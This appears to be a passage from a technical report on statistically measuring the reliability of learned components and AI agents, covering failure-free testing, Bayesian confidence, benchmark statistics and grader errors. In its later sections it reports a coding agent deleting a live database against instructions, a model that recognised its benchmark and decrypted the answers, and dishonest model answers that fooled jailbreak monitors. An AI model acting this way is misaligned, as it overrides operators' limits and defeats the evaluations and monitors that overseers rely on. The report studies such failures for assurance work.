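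A test record with one failure can support more confidence than a record with none. If results were perfectly correlated, all the tests would pass or all would fail, so a single failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation. In the worked example with 1 percent doubt, 300,000 failure-free demands leave the assessor 82 percent confident. If one isolated demand in the middle of the run had failed, the assessor's confidence under the same model would be 99.9 percent.

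Salako and Zhao write that confidence can then approach certainty as successes continue, but under their model the gain in this example does not last. After a million demands with one failure, confidence is at most about 88 percent. A system at the goal of 10⁻⁵ should have failed about ten times by then, so a single failure makes it more plausible that the system is worse than the goal and fails in rare bursts.

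Isolated failures can also leave the assessor with no confidence at all that the system meets its goal. This happens if the prior belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as the prior belief that the system meets its goal. Every possibility in which the system meets its goal could then have involved perfect correlation, which an isolated failure rules out.

The failure is useful because it shows that the tests can trigger failures and that the oracle reports them. An assessor can get some of the same reassurance by planting known errors and resetting the system between tests. Salako and Zhao likewise conclude that an assessor needs separate evidence against the pessimistic explanations of a clean record. Their model covers only simple correlation, in which each result depends on the one before and the pattern never changes, so it would not fit a fault that appears only in one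 season.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

The most serious objection to CBI is that its results depend heavily on θ, which is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues would first estimate θ from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults after long operation. They would then lower the estimate to allow for doubts about the records. Failure-free simulation could raise it again.

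By the track-record formula for development methods, ten successes in ten projects would justify about 92 percent confidence, close to the θ of 0.9 in the worked example. But a success here means a pfd of at most 10⁻⁵, ten times stricter than the claim the assessor wants to support. Showing this for one earlier system by testing alone would take about 460,000 failure-free demands, more than the 26,600 the new system needs. An earlier system with long service might have accumulated that many, but a new type of system has no such predecessors.

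Zhao and colleagues' main answer is a simple safety subsystem, much like channel B, that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop when the learned components go wrong. Verifying this subsystem could then provide strong prior confidence, but only if it is enough to prevent the accidents in question. They concede that how to support beliefs as strong as automated vehicles require still needs research. Salako and Muhammad also list how best to obtain even partial beliefs from experts as an open question.

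Other critics find the worst case too pessimistic to be useful, since one failure among millions of successes can leave no confidence at all. Salako and Muhammad call this reaction misguided, because the result is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs allow. An assessor who finds it too pessimistic must know something else about the system, and can add that to the stated beliefs if there is evidence for it.

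That reply is right about what the calculation means, but it doesn't settle what a regulator should do. A low worst-case figure means the evidence does not support the claim, but the system may still be good. Refusing it can do harm if the alternative is more dangerous, as it may be when a tired human would otherwise drive the car. A regulator in that position also needs a best estimate, and the gap between the two figures indicates how much the estimate depends on beliefs that nobody has justified.

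## Measuring the reliability of a trained component

The formulas for failure-free tests and for Bayesian updating apply to a pedestrian detector as they do to other software, as long as the results come from statistical testing. Developers of a learned component nearly always have a test set, labelled examples that they kept out of training. Whether testing on this set counts as statistical testing depends mainly on how they chose the examples.

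Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that quoting a component's accuracy on a test set assumes that the set represents the operational profile. It often doesn't, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples of each class. They want the component to do well on all the classes and may not yet know how people will use it. A test set drawn at random from that collection has the same artificial balance.

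The other conditions for failure-free tests apply too, with correct labels replacing a reliable test oracle. The examples must also not have been used at any stage of development.

### From images to encounters

Suppose testers run a detector on 10,000 independent images, each with a pedestrian in it, and it misses none. By the 3/n rule they can conclude, with 95 percent confidence in the classical sense, that the miss rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At ten images (frames) a second, this limit still allows

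36,000 × 0.0003 ≈ 11

missed images for every hour that a pedestrian is in view. Bringing the limit down to one miss in 1,000 such hours would take about 108 million images without a miss.

The miss rate per image does not show whether misses are scattered or consecutive. Images arrive a tenth of a second apart, so eleven misses in a row would hide a pedestrian for more than a second, while eleven scattered misses might do no harm. In 2018 an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to the National Academies committee, the car's perception system kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed braking. A tester who counted only whether the software had detected something in each image could have given that sequence a good score.

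A better unit is the encounter, which runs from the moment a pedestrian comes into range until the danger has passed. The component fails if it does not confirm the pedestrian in time for the car to brake. Counting encounters also deals with the dependence between successive images of the same person. If 10,000 images come from encounters with m images each, they are worth roughly

10,000 / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

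independent images, where ρ is the correlation between results within an encounter. With 50 images per encounter, that is about 1,700 images if ρ is 0.1, 390 if ρ is 0.5 and only 200 if ρ is 1. The limit on the miss rate rises from 0.03 percent to about 0.18, 0.77 and 1.5 percent respectively. A test without misses gives no information about ρ, because nobody can see whether misses cluster. The cautious choice is to count the 200 encounters.

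Pai's taxiing example requires 26,393 independent images. Testers who kept all 12 images from each approach would collect that many in about 2,200 approaches. If each approach counts as only one independent test, the 95 percent upper limit would be about 1.4 missed signs in 1,000 even if the system missed none, which is seven times what the safety target allows.

Encounters can depend on one another too. Two hundred encounters recorded on one street in one afternoon share the weather, the camera and perhaps some pedestrians. Testers can check whether results vary more between drives than chance would explain and, if so, count drives instead of encounters. Developers should also avoid splitting a drive between the training and test data, because the test set would then contain near-copies of training images.

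Some components output a number that is almost never exactly right. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, discuss a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway. They call any gap between the estimate and the true distance an error, and treat it as a failure only when, for instance, it exceeds a set bound. The assessor has to fix that bound and choose a unit, such as one taxi run, before counting failures.

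### Data that do not match use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used for testing and the data a component receives in service. The National Academies committee reports that systems for diagnosing pneumonia and retinal diseases did poorly on data from other hospitals or devices. Testing on data from the hospital that supplied the training data could not have revealed this problem.

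A miss rate that varies between sources by more than chance is a warning sign. The remedy is to keep whole hospitals, or whole cities for a car, out of training and test on them. Each hospital or city then counts as one observation of how performance varies from place to place. If one hospital in 20 has equipment that makes the system fail, a test on ten hospitals has a 60 percent chance of including no hospital with that equipment.

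When testers know how the mix of inputs differs, they can correct for it with the same weights as in importance sampling. Let wᵢ be the probability of test case i in use divided by its probability in the test set, and let fᵢ be 1 if the component fails on it and 0 otherwise. The reweighted estimate is

failure probability ≈ Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because a few cases dominate it. The effective sample size is a rough measure of the loss:

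n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If a pedestrian detector is tested on 9,500 encounters by day and 500 at night, but the car will meet half its pedestrians at night, each daytime encounter gets a weight of 0.526 and each night-time one a weight of 10. If the detector misses ten pedestrians by day and ten at night, the raw miss rate is 0.2 percent, but the reweighted rate is about 1.05 percent. The 10,000 encounters have an effective sample size of 1,900, but even this overstates the precision of the estimate. Because the miss rate is higher at night, where the weights are larger, the standard error is about 0.31 percentage points, the same as for roughly 1,060 unweighted encounters.

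Reweighting cannot correct for conditions missing from the test set. If the set contains no snow, for example, the effective sample size will not reflect the gap because it depends only on the cases present. Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each condition is the same in testing and in use. If the night-time tests took place on lit streets and the car will drive on unlit ones, the weight for "night" does not correct for the difference in lighting.

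It also fails when many conditions differ at once. In the example, one mismatch cut the effective sample to 19 percent of the original. Two independent mismatches of that size would leave an effective sample of 361 encounters out of 10,000, and four would leave 13. For raw images, which differ in thousands of ways, the weights are also very hard to estimate. The mix of conditions may also keep changing. Pai notes that a component's miss probability holds only while the distribution of its inputs is stable, so a claim has to include how long that is.

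### Using a test set more than once

A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing a failure-free test designed for 95 percent confidence. If developers try 20 such versions, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Reporting only the version that passed would be badly misleading. When a test set has been overused, the component usually does better on it than on fresh data collected in the same way.

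The safest remedy is to have someone else hold a test set that the developers can use only once. If they need several attempts, the testers can make each one stricter. To keep the total risk of passing a version whose failure rate is at the limit p to 5 percent over 20 attempts, each attempt can carry a risk of only 0.25 percent, which requires about 6/p failure-free encounters instead of 3/p. The developers can revise the component after each attempt without invalidating this correction, as long as they learn only that it failed. The correction no longer works if they see which encounters it failed on and train on them, because those encounters are then training data.

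### Wrong labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular data sets. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels and people then checked them. Correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked, which is reassuring for researchers comparing models, but an assurance case needs the failure rate itself. If 3.3 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect component would appear to fail on 3.3 percent of images, and a component with a measured error of 1 percent would have to be repeating many of the labellers' mistakes.

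People can recheck every case where the component and the label disagree. If they often find that the component was right, the labels are poor. But rechecking disagreements will not find a pedestrian in dark clothing whom both the labeller and the detector overlooked. If labellers overlook one pedestrian in 200, testers cannot support a claim that the detector misses fewer than 0.5 percent of pedestrians unless they find out how many of the overlooked pedestrians it also missed.

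Having two people label the same recordings separately gives an estimate of how many pedestrians the recordings contain. Suppose each person finds 9,800 pedestrians and 9,700 of these are the same. Together they have found 9,900. If they overlook people independently, the total is about 9,800²/9,700, or 9,901, so only one pedestrian is missing from both lists. This estimate is probably too low because a pedestrian who is hard for one labeller to see is likely to be hard for the other, just as Eckhardt and Lee argued that an input that is hard for one program is likely to be hard for another. A lidar recording is a better second source because different things make a person hard to detect with lidar.

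### Retraining

Retraining can change nearly all of a network's parameters at once, so any output may change, including outputs on images that the old version handled correctly. By contrast, a programmer who changes one module can sometimes show that the rest of the program behaves as before. Even if the retrained network has the same overall miss rate as the old version, it can miss different people. The old test results come from a version that is no longer in service. A component that kept learning in use would have no fixed failure rate to measure, and Pai's definitions cover only networks that have stopped learning.

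Developers can repeat the tests, but they have often trained the new version on the failures of the old one. Comparing the two versions directly can save some of the earlier evidence, because

P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(new fails and old does not)

In a hypothetical example, a detector runs whenever a radar triggers it, as SMIRK's does. Tests have shown with 95 percent confidence that the old version is wrong on at most one trigger in 1,000. Engineers run the old and new versions on 300,000 unlabelled recorded triggers, and the outputs differ on 60. People examine only those 60 and find 12 on which the new version is wrong and the old one is right. With 95 percent confidence, this happens on fewer than 6.5 triggers in 100,000. Adding the two limits gives at most about 1.07 errors per 1,000 triggers for the new version. Confidence in this total is at least 90 percent, because either limit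 could be wrong.

This comparison works only if the recordings resemble future use and were not used in the retraining. The evidence also gets weaker with every update, because each comparison adds its own failures and chance of error.

### Rare groups and the CUBICS method

A detector can have a low overall miss rate and still have a very high one for a small group. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 10,000 encounters will include about ten wheelchair users. If the detector misses none of the ten, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than 26 percent of wheelchair users. Testers can add encounters with wheelchair users, and about 300 without a miss would lower that limit to 1 percent. When they calculate the overall rate, they must then weight the results by how common the group is.

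Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply the same idea to driving conditions. Their method divides the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each. With r successes and s failures, the estimated probability of success is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

which is what a uniform prior gives. The method also reports an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Weighting each estimate by how often the situation occurs gives an overall figure.

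Herd and colleagues tested an object detector, YOLOv12, on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a large collection of labelled driving scenes. These are some of their results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
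| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The detector did badly in fog, which is not apparent from the overall figure of 65 percent. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a case for collecting more data or restricting use. The evidence of a weakness is already fairly strong. If the 22 people were independent observations, the 95 percent interval for the share found would run from about 8 to 45 percent, well below the overall figure. But several of them may have appeared in the same image. None of these figures is a hazard rate, because the method counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as someone directly in front of the car.

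Herd and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the pooled figure is overconfident, because their combined estimate for people has the same value but about 21 times the uncertainty. If the images are an independent random sample of use, the pooled count already gives the right margin of error for the average, including chance variation in the weather. Much of the extra uncertainty probably comes from the prior, which adds two imaginary observations for each situation and so has more influence when there are more situations. Separate counts for each situation are still useful because they let engineers recalculate the average for a place with more fog, or exclude fog from the ODD.

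In service, the car's situation may be uncertain. If the estimated probability of rain is 80 percent, the method counts each failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. Wrong information about the situation is more damaging than uncertainty. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into other situations and judged the method robust to moderate mistakes, because the ranking of the situations did not change. The estimates for rare situations can still change a lot. Moving 1 percent of the clear-day results into the fog group would raise the estimated share found in fog from 25 to about 51 percent.

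They acknowledge other limits. Ten conditions with three values each would make 59,049 situations, most of them with little or no data. The method never discounts old evidence, so it adapts slowly if performance changes. The overall figure also doesn't account for conditions that nobody thought to define.

### Splitting the input space into cells

Zhao and colleagues divide the inputs much more finely. Their method splits the whole input space into small cells and estimates two numbers for each cell i: Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in it, and λᵢ, the probability that the component misclassifies an input from it. As with the types of driving scenario, the overall failure probability is the weighted sum

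λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the method further in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. The tester first finds the smallest distance between two data points with different labels. Cells smaller than this should each have a single correct label. The tester then fits a smooth curve to recorded data to estimate how likely each cell is, feeds the component random inputs from each cell and counts how many it gets wrong. Finally, the tester adds up the results and their variances.

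Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a challenge from the engineering company Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a square. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they divided the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250) with sides of 0.004. They also tried the method on two artificial sets of points and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST handwritten digits.

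| Data | Ordinary test error | Average over cells | Weighted by probability of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For the Siemens points, the weighted figure is higher than the plain average because many inputs fall near the boundary between the two classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. The low figures for all three sets of points are harder to accept, though Zhao and colleagues attribute them to the networks' robustness. The method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the ordinary test error estimates the same probability, and the two estimates should not differ by a factor of ten.

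A likely cause is that the method labels cells containing no data by a vote among the component's own outputs, so a cell where the component is always wrong counts as one where it is always right. That would explain why the gap is largest for the sparse data, which leave more cells empty, and smallest for the dense data. Zhao and colleagues concede that relying on the vote is a strong assumption if the component does very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label those regions.

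The margins of error also look too small. For the Siemens points, the estimate is 0.4891 percent and its 97.5 percent upper limit is 0.4899 percent. The formula gives this limit only if the published variance, 0.000004, is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88 percent. The calculation also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, although neighbouring cells share data.

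For images, the estimates are higher than the test error because the method also tests random changes to each image's pixels. The method assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, so it does not establish whether a camera would produce such changes.

### The trouble with high dimensions

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in each input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and dividing the range of each into three parts would make about 10³⁷⁴ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second network to compress each MNIST image into 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image into 16, and tested only the most probable cells in that smaller space. At 0.43 seconds per cell, the 170,000 cells they tested for MNIST would take about 20 hours. They suggest covering the cells that account for 99 percent of use and assuming that the component always fails in the rest,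 which would prevent anyone from claiming a failure probability below 1 percent, however good the component.

Dong and colleagues instead pick recorded images at random, test small changes to each and weight the results by each image's probability. This seems to count probability twice. If the recordings follow the operational profile, common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample, so a plain average would be enough. Suppose nine images in ten come from an easy region, where the component never fails, and one in ten comes from a hard region of the same size, where it fails 10 percent of the time. The true failure rate is 1 percent, but weighting by probability again gives an estimate of about 0.12 percent.

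Dong and colleagues' two case studies still show what the method can be used for. In one, a simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, while inspecting equipment. A fault tree linked misclassification to the vehicle getting too close to the equipment. The estimated failure probability fell after adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data. In the other, a real wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut its detector's average precision, a summary of precision and recall, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

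The method also lets engineers estimate the operational profile from unlabelled recordings, which are cheap, and recalculate the sum with new weights if use changes. For a claim in an assurance case, though, a fresh sample of correctly labelled encounters requires fewer assumptions, and the assessor can use it to check the cell estimates.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a component's outputs by letting it give a set of possible answers instead of one. For example, a tester might have a detector that assigns probabilities to "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and 999 labelled images that were not used in training. The tester gives each image a score equal to one minus the probability that the detector assigned to the correct answer, then finds the 990th smallest score. For a new image, the output includes every answer whose score is no higher than that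 value, which may be one answer, both or neither.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that the output includes the correct answer is at least 990/1,000, or 99 percent. In general, with n labelled images and a permitted error rate α, the tester uses the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so the method is useful for components that nobody can inspect. Pai cites work that uses this method to derive lower bounds on the reliability of neural networks.

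The guarantee is an average in two respects. It averages over all the sets of 999 images that the tester might have drawn. For any particular set, the true share of correct outputs will usually be between about 98.3 and 99.5 percent. It also averages over new images, so it has the same weakness as accuracy. A component that misses every pedestrian can still satisfy the guarantee if pedestrians are rare.

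Testers can avoid that result by using only images with pedestrians to set the threshold. The output will then include "pedestrian" for at least 99 percent of pedestrians on average, but it could still omit that label for every pedestrian in fog at dawn. A separate threshold for each situation would prevent this, but n examples can support a guarantee of at most n/(n + 1). Herd and colleagues' data include 22 people in fog, which limits the guarantee for fog to about 96 percent.

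The guarantee also fails if the inputs change, or if the examples are successive frames of a few encounters. Even when it holds, it limits only how often the set leaves out the right answer. A component that always gave both answers would satisfy it, but a car that braked whenever "pedestrian" was in the set would brake all the time. Rare failures also still take many examples to measure. To guarantee that the set includes the pedestrian in 9,999 encounters out of 10,000, testers need at least 9,999 labelled encounters.

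## Measuring general-purpose models and agents

A pedestrian detector performs a single task, so testers can define what counts as a demand, collect encounters from real roads and count the misses. A general-purpose language model has no fixed task. One office might use it to summarise contracts while another uses the same model to write software. Developers also turn these models into agents by adding a program called a scaffold, which gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a database, and lets it act repeatedly until it finishes a task. An agent can therefore do damage directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

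### No agreed operational profile

A probability of failure on demand (pfd) applies to only one pattern of use, and every customer uses a general-purpose model differently. An agent that handles order enquiries better than refunds will fail more often in a shop where a larger share of requests are for refunds. A developer who sells the agent to several shops therefore has no single pfd to put in an assurance case.

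Publishing a failure rate for each kind of request would let customers calculate the rate for their own use. That is practical for a shop's agent but not for a model that people use for almost anything. The mix of requests also changes in response to the model. People who find that an agent handles short tasks well start giving it longer ones, so last year's logs contain easier work than this year's. Because requirements differ so much between applications, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) has introduced TEVV-Athlon, a framework that evaluators can adapt to each one.

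### Users who look for failures

Some users choose inputs to make the model fail. If one prompt in 1,000 gets a harmful answer, an attacker who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A real attacker will do better by learning from each refusal. Once a wording works, other people can copy it, so a very rare prompt can quickly become common.

A claim about attackers has to include their resources, for example five specialists with two weeks of access. Each team then counts as one test, however many prompts it tries. If ten independent teams all fail, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 26 percent of similar teams would succeed.

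Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (an input that gets round a model's safeguards). Assessors can use that result to put an upper limit on the risk only if they know how likely the search was to find such a jailbreak. When working as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but Anthropic ran that test without the extra safeguards it applies in production. An attacker faces the model and those safeguards together, so a safety claim needs the attack success rate against the combination.

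Attack success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. If an attack works on 10 percent of tries, a team that counts single tries reports 10 percent, while a team that counts a success when any of ten independent tries works reports about 65 percent. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Chouldechova and colleagues, which found that such measurement choices often cause the reported differences.

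### Two meanings of a benchmark score

Developers mostly measure general-purpose models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a program or another model. In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of such tests. The summary, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

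The two have different margins of error. Suppose a benchmark has T tasks and the agent attempts each one K times. Let B be the variance of its success probability between tasks, and W the average variance between runs of the same task. Then

squared standard error of benchmark accuracy = W/(TK)

squared standard error of generalized accuracy = B/T + W/(TK)

Two hypothetical agents each average 90 percent on 100 tasks, with five runs per task. The erratic agent has a 90 percent chance of passing each task on each run. The consistent agent always passes 90 of the tasks and always fails the other ten. A tester who treated the 500 runs as independent would give both agents a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. That margin is right for the erratic agent, but the consistent agent's margin on new tasks is 5.9 points. Repeating a task gives no new information about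 the consistent agent, so only testing it on more tasks would narrow its margin.

NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A customer choosing between them should care about generalized accuracy, but even that covers only questions like those in the benchmark, which are not a random sample of the customer's work.

### Separating difficulty from ability

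NIST recommends a family of statistical models that estimate how hard each question is as well as how able each language model is. In the simplest form,

ln[P/(1 − P)] = ability − difficulty

where P is the chance of a correct answer. A language model with an ability of 2 has an 88 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50 percent chance at difficulty 2 and a 12 percent chance at difficulty 4. Analysts usually assume that the difficulties follow a bell curve. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a similar term for each prompt, so that repeated runs of one prompt do not count as separate evidence.

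NIST applied this approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. On another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83 percent on both word problems about tables and questions about logical validity, but their scores on the table problems were more consistent from run to run and varied more between questions.

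When its assumptions hold, the method gives narrower margins of error than simple averaging. But a safety claim often depends on the few hardest or most dangerous prompts, and a bell curve fitted mainly to ordinary questions is weak evidence about those.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects of models, tasks and scaffolds together, along with how much each kind of effect varies. They then asked how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models:

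reliability = V_M / [V_M + V_MT/T + V_MS/S + V_R/(TS)]

V_M is the variance between models. V_MT measures how much particular models suit particular tasks, and V_MS measures how much they suit particular scaffolds. V_R is the remaining variation, T is the number of tasks, and S is the number of scaffolds. A reliability of 1 would mean that new tasks and scaffolds never change the ranking.

Suppose the four variances are 1, 1, 0.5 and 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.77, and even infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.80. Using 25 tasks and four scaffolds takes the same number of runs and gives 0.83.

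Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across benchmarks, and using infinitely many tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, so developers should test the exact combination they will deploy. Even a reliable ranking does not establish a system's failure rate, because a flaw that lowers every system's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

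### Eight successes in a row

The erratic and consistent agents have the same average, but they would behave very differently in use.

| | Erratic agent | Consistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight attempts at one task | 43% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts at one task | over 99.9% | 90% |
| Success on eight different tasks | 43% | 43% |

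If p is an agent's chance of success on a given task, its chance of succeeding k times in a row on a randomly chosen task is the average of pᵏ over all tasks. For the erratic agent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. For two attempts, the average of p² is the square of the mean of p plus the variance of p between tasks, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula for coincident failures. For a given mean, more variation between tasks therefore makes an agent more likely to repeat a success.

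Which agent is safer depends on how people use it. A company that repeats the same few tasks can find out which ones the consistent agent fails and stop assigning them. It can correct the erratic agent's failures by retrying, but only if something detects each failure and the failed attempt did no harm. Neither approach helps with a job of eight different tasks drawn at random, since both agents finish it 43 percent of the time.

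A handful of runs on any one task are too few to distinguish the two agents. The erratic agent passes all five runs on 59 percent of tasks. Five successes in five runs show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of success on that task is above 55 percent.

### How reliable are current agents?

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency and other properties that average success leaves out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer-service worker who can change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent. Their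 twelve metrics fall into four groups.

| Property | What the metrics compare | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, actions, order of actions and costs over repeated runs | Outcomes often varied, and agents chose similar actions in different orders |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool faults, new data formats and reworded instructions | Most agents coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
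| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but on GAIA it did not separate successes from failures any better |
| Safety | How often agents broke set rules, and how serious the violations were | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues measured outcome consistency by averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the measured success rate on a task. With enough runs, the erratic agent would score 0.64 and the consistent agent 1. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, because the metric is designed to measure reliability separately from ability. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency.

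The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Over 24 months of model releases, the score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose substantially.

The result is a useful warning, but they acknowledge that the overall score depends on how they defined and weighted the metrics. Using only five runs also makes random behaviour look more consistent than it is. An agent that passes each task half the time should score 0 on outcome consistency, but over five runs it would average 0.2. They used only one scaffold per benchmark, and only 26 τ-bench tasks remained after they removed the faulty ones.

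Twenty-six tasks are too few to support a strong safety claim. If an agent broke no rules in any of the 130 runs, and the runs were independent, the 3/n rule would put its violation rate below 2.3 percent. But if runs of the same task always turned out alike, there would be only 26 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 11 percent.

Rabanser and colleagues want evaluators to repeat runs and vary the conditions as standard practice, which NIST may be able to encourage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices. Researchers presented the reliability findings in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

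### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy was markedly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Agents' confidence also matched their success better on the sound tasks, since a wrong key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve. An agent can fail a faulty task in the same way every time, so repeatable scores are not evidence that the key is correct.

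An answer key that rejects correct answers makes a model or agent score lower than it should. If the safety claim is that an agent does its job dependably, this error is at least on the side of caution. But many safety claims about general-purpose models are that a model is not capable of something dangerous, and a score that is too low makes those claims look better supported than they are.

Leaked answers inflate scores. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, but a model can come across the benchmark's answers in academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained by decryption is not evidence of search skill, although it does demonstrate other abilities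 that an assessor might want to know about.

Outsiders often cannot check whether test data has leaked into a model's training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that, in a 2025 index of developers' transparency, no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Keeping test data secret makes leaks much less likely, but the data can still contain wrong labels or tasks unlike real work.

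### Errors by model graders

Many tasks have no answer key that a simple program can apply, so evaluators use a language model as the test oracle. Rabanser and colleagues used one to judge rule violations and list this as a limitation of their study.

People can correct for a grader's errors on average by checking a random sample. Suppose a grader marks 2 percent of 10,000 independent answers as harmful. Treated as fact, that gives a 95 percent interval of about 1.7 to 2.3 percent. People then label 500 further answers, on which the grader flags ten. They find that two of the ten are harmless and that it overlooked seven harmful ones. The true count is 15, one percentage point more than the grader's, so

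corrected rate = 2% + (15 − 10)/500 = 3%

The corrected figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points and lies outside the first interval. The 500 human labels alone would also give 3 percent, with a margin of 1.5 points, so the grader's 10,000 verdicts add only a little precision. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free software package that includes such corrections.

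The correction assumes that people label the answers correctly and that the grader makes the same kinds of error on both sets. If harmful answers are very rare, 500 labels will probably include none, and the correction cannot show how often the grader misses them. Some answers also fool graders systematically. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Panfilov and colleagues in which advanced models gave dishonest answers that fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor tested. A safety claim that relies on a model grader therefore needs that grader's measured error rate on the kind of answer it will judge.

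### A time horizon between 11 and 270 hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. This is close to NIST's approach, but uses human working time in place of estimated difficulty.

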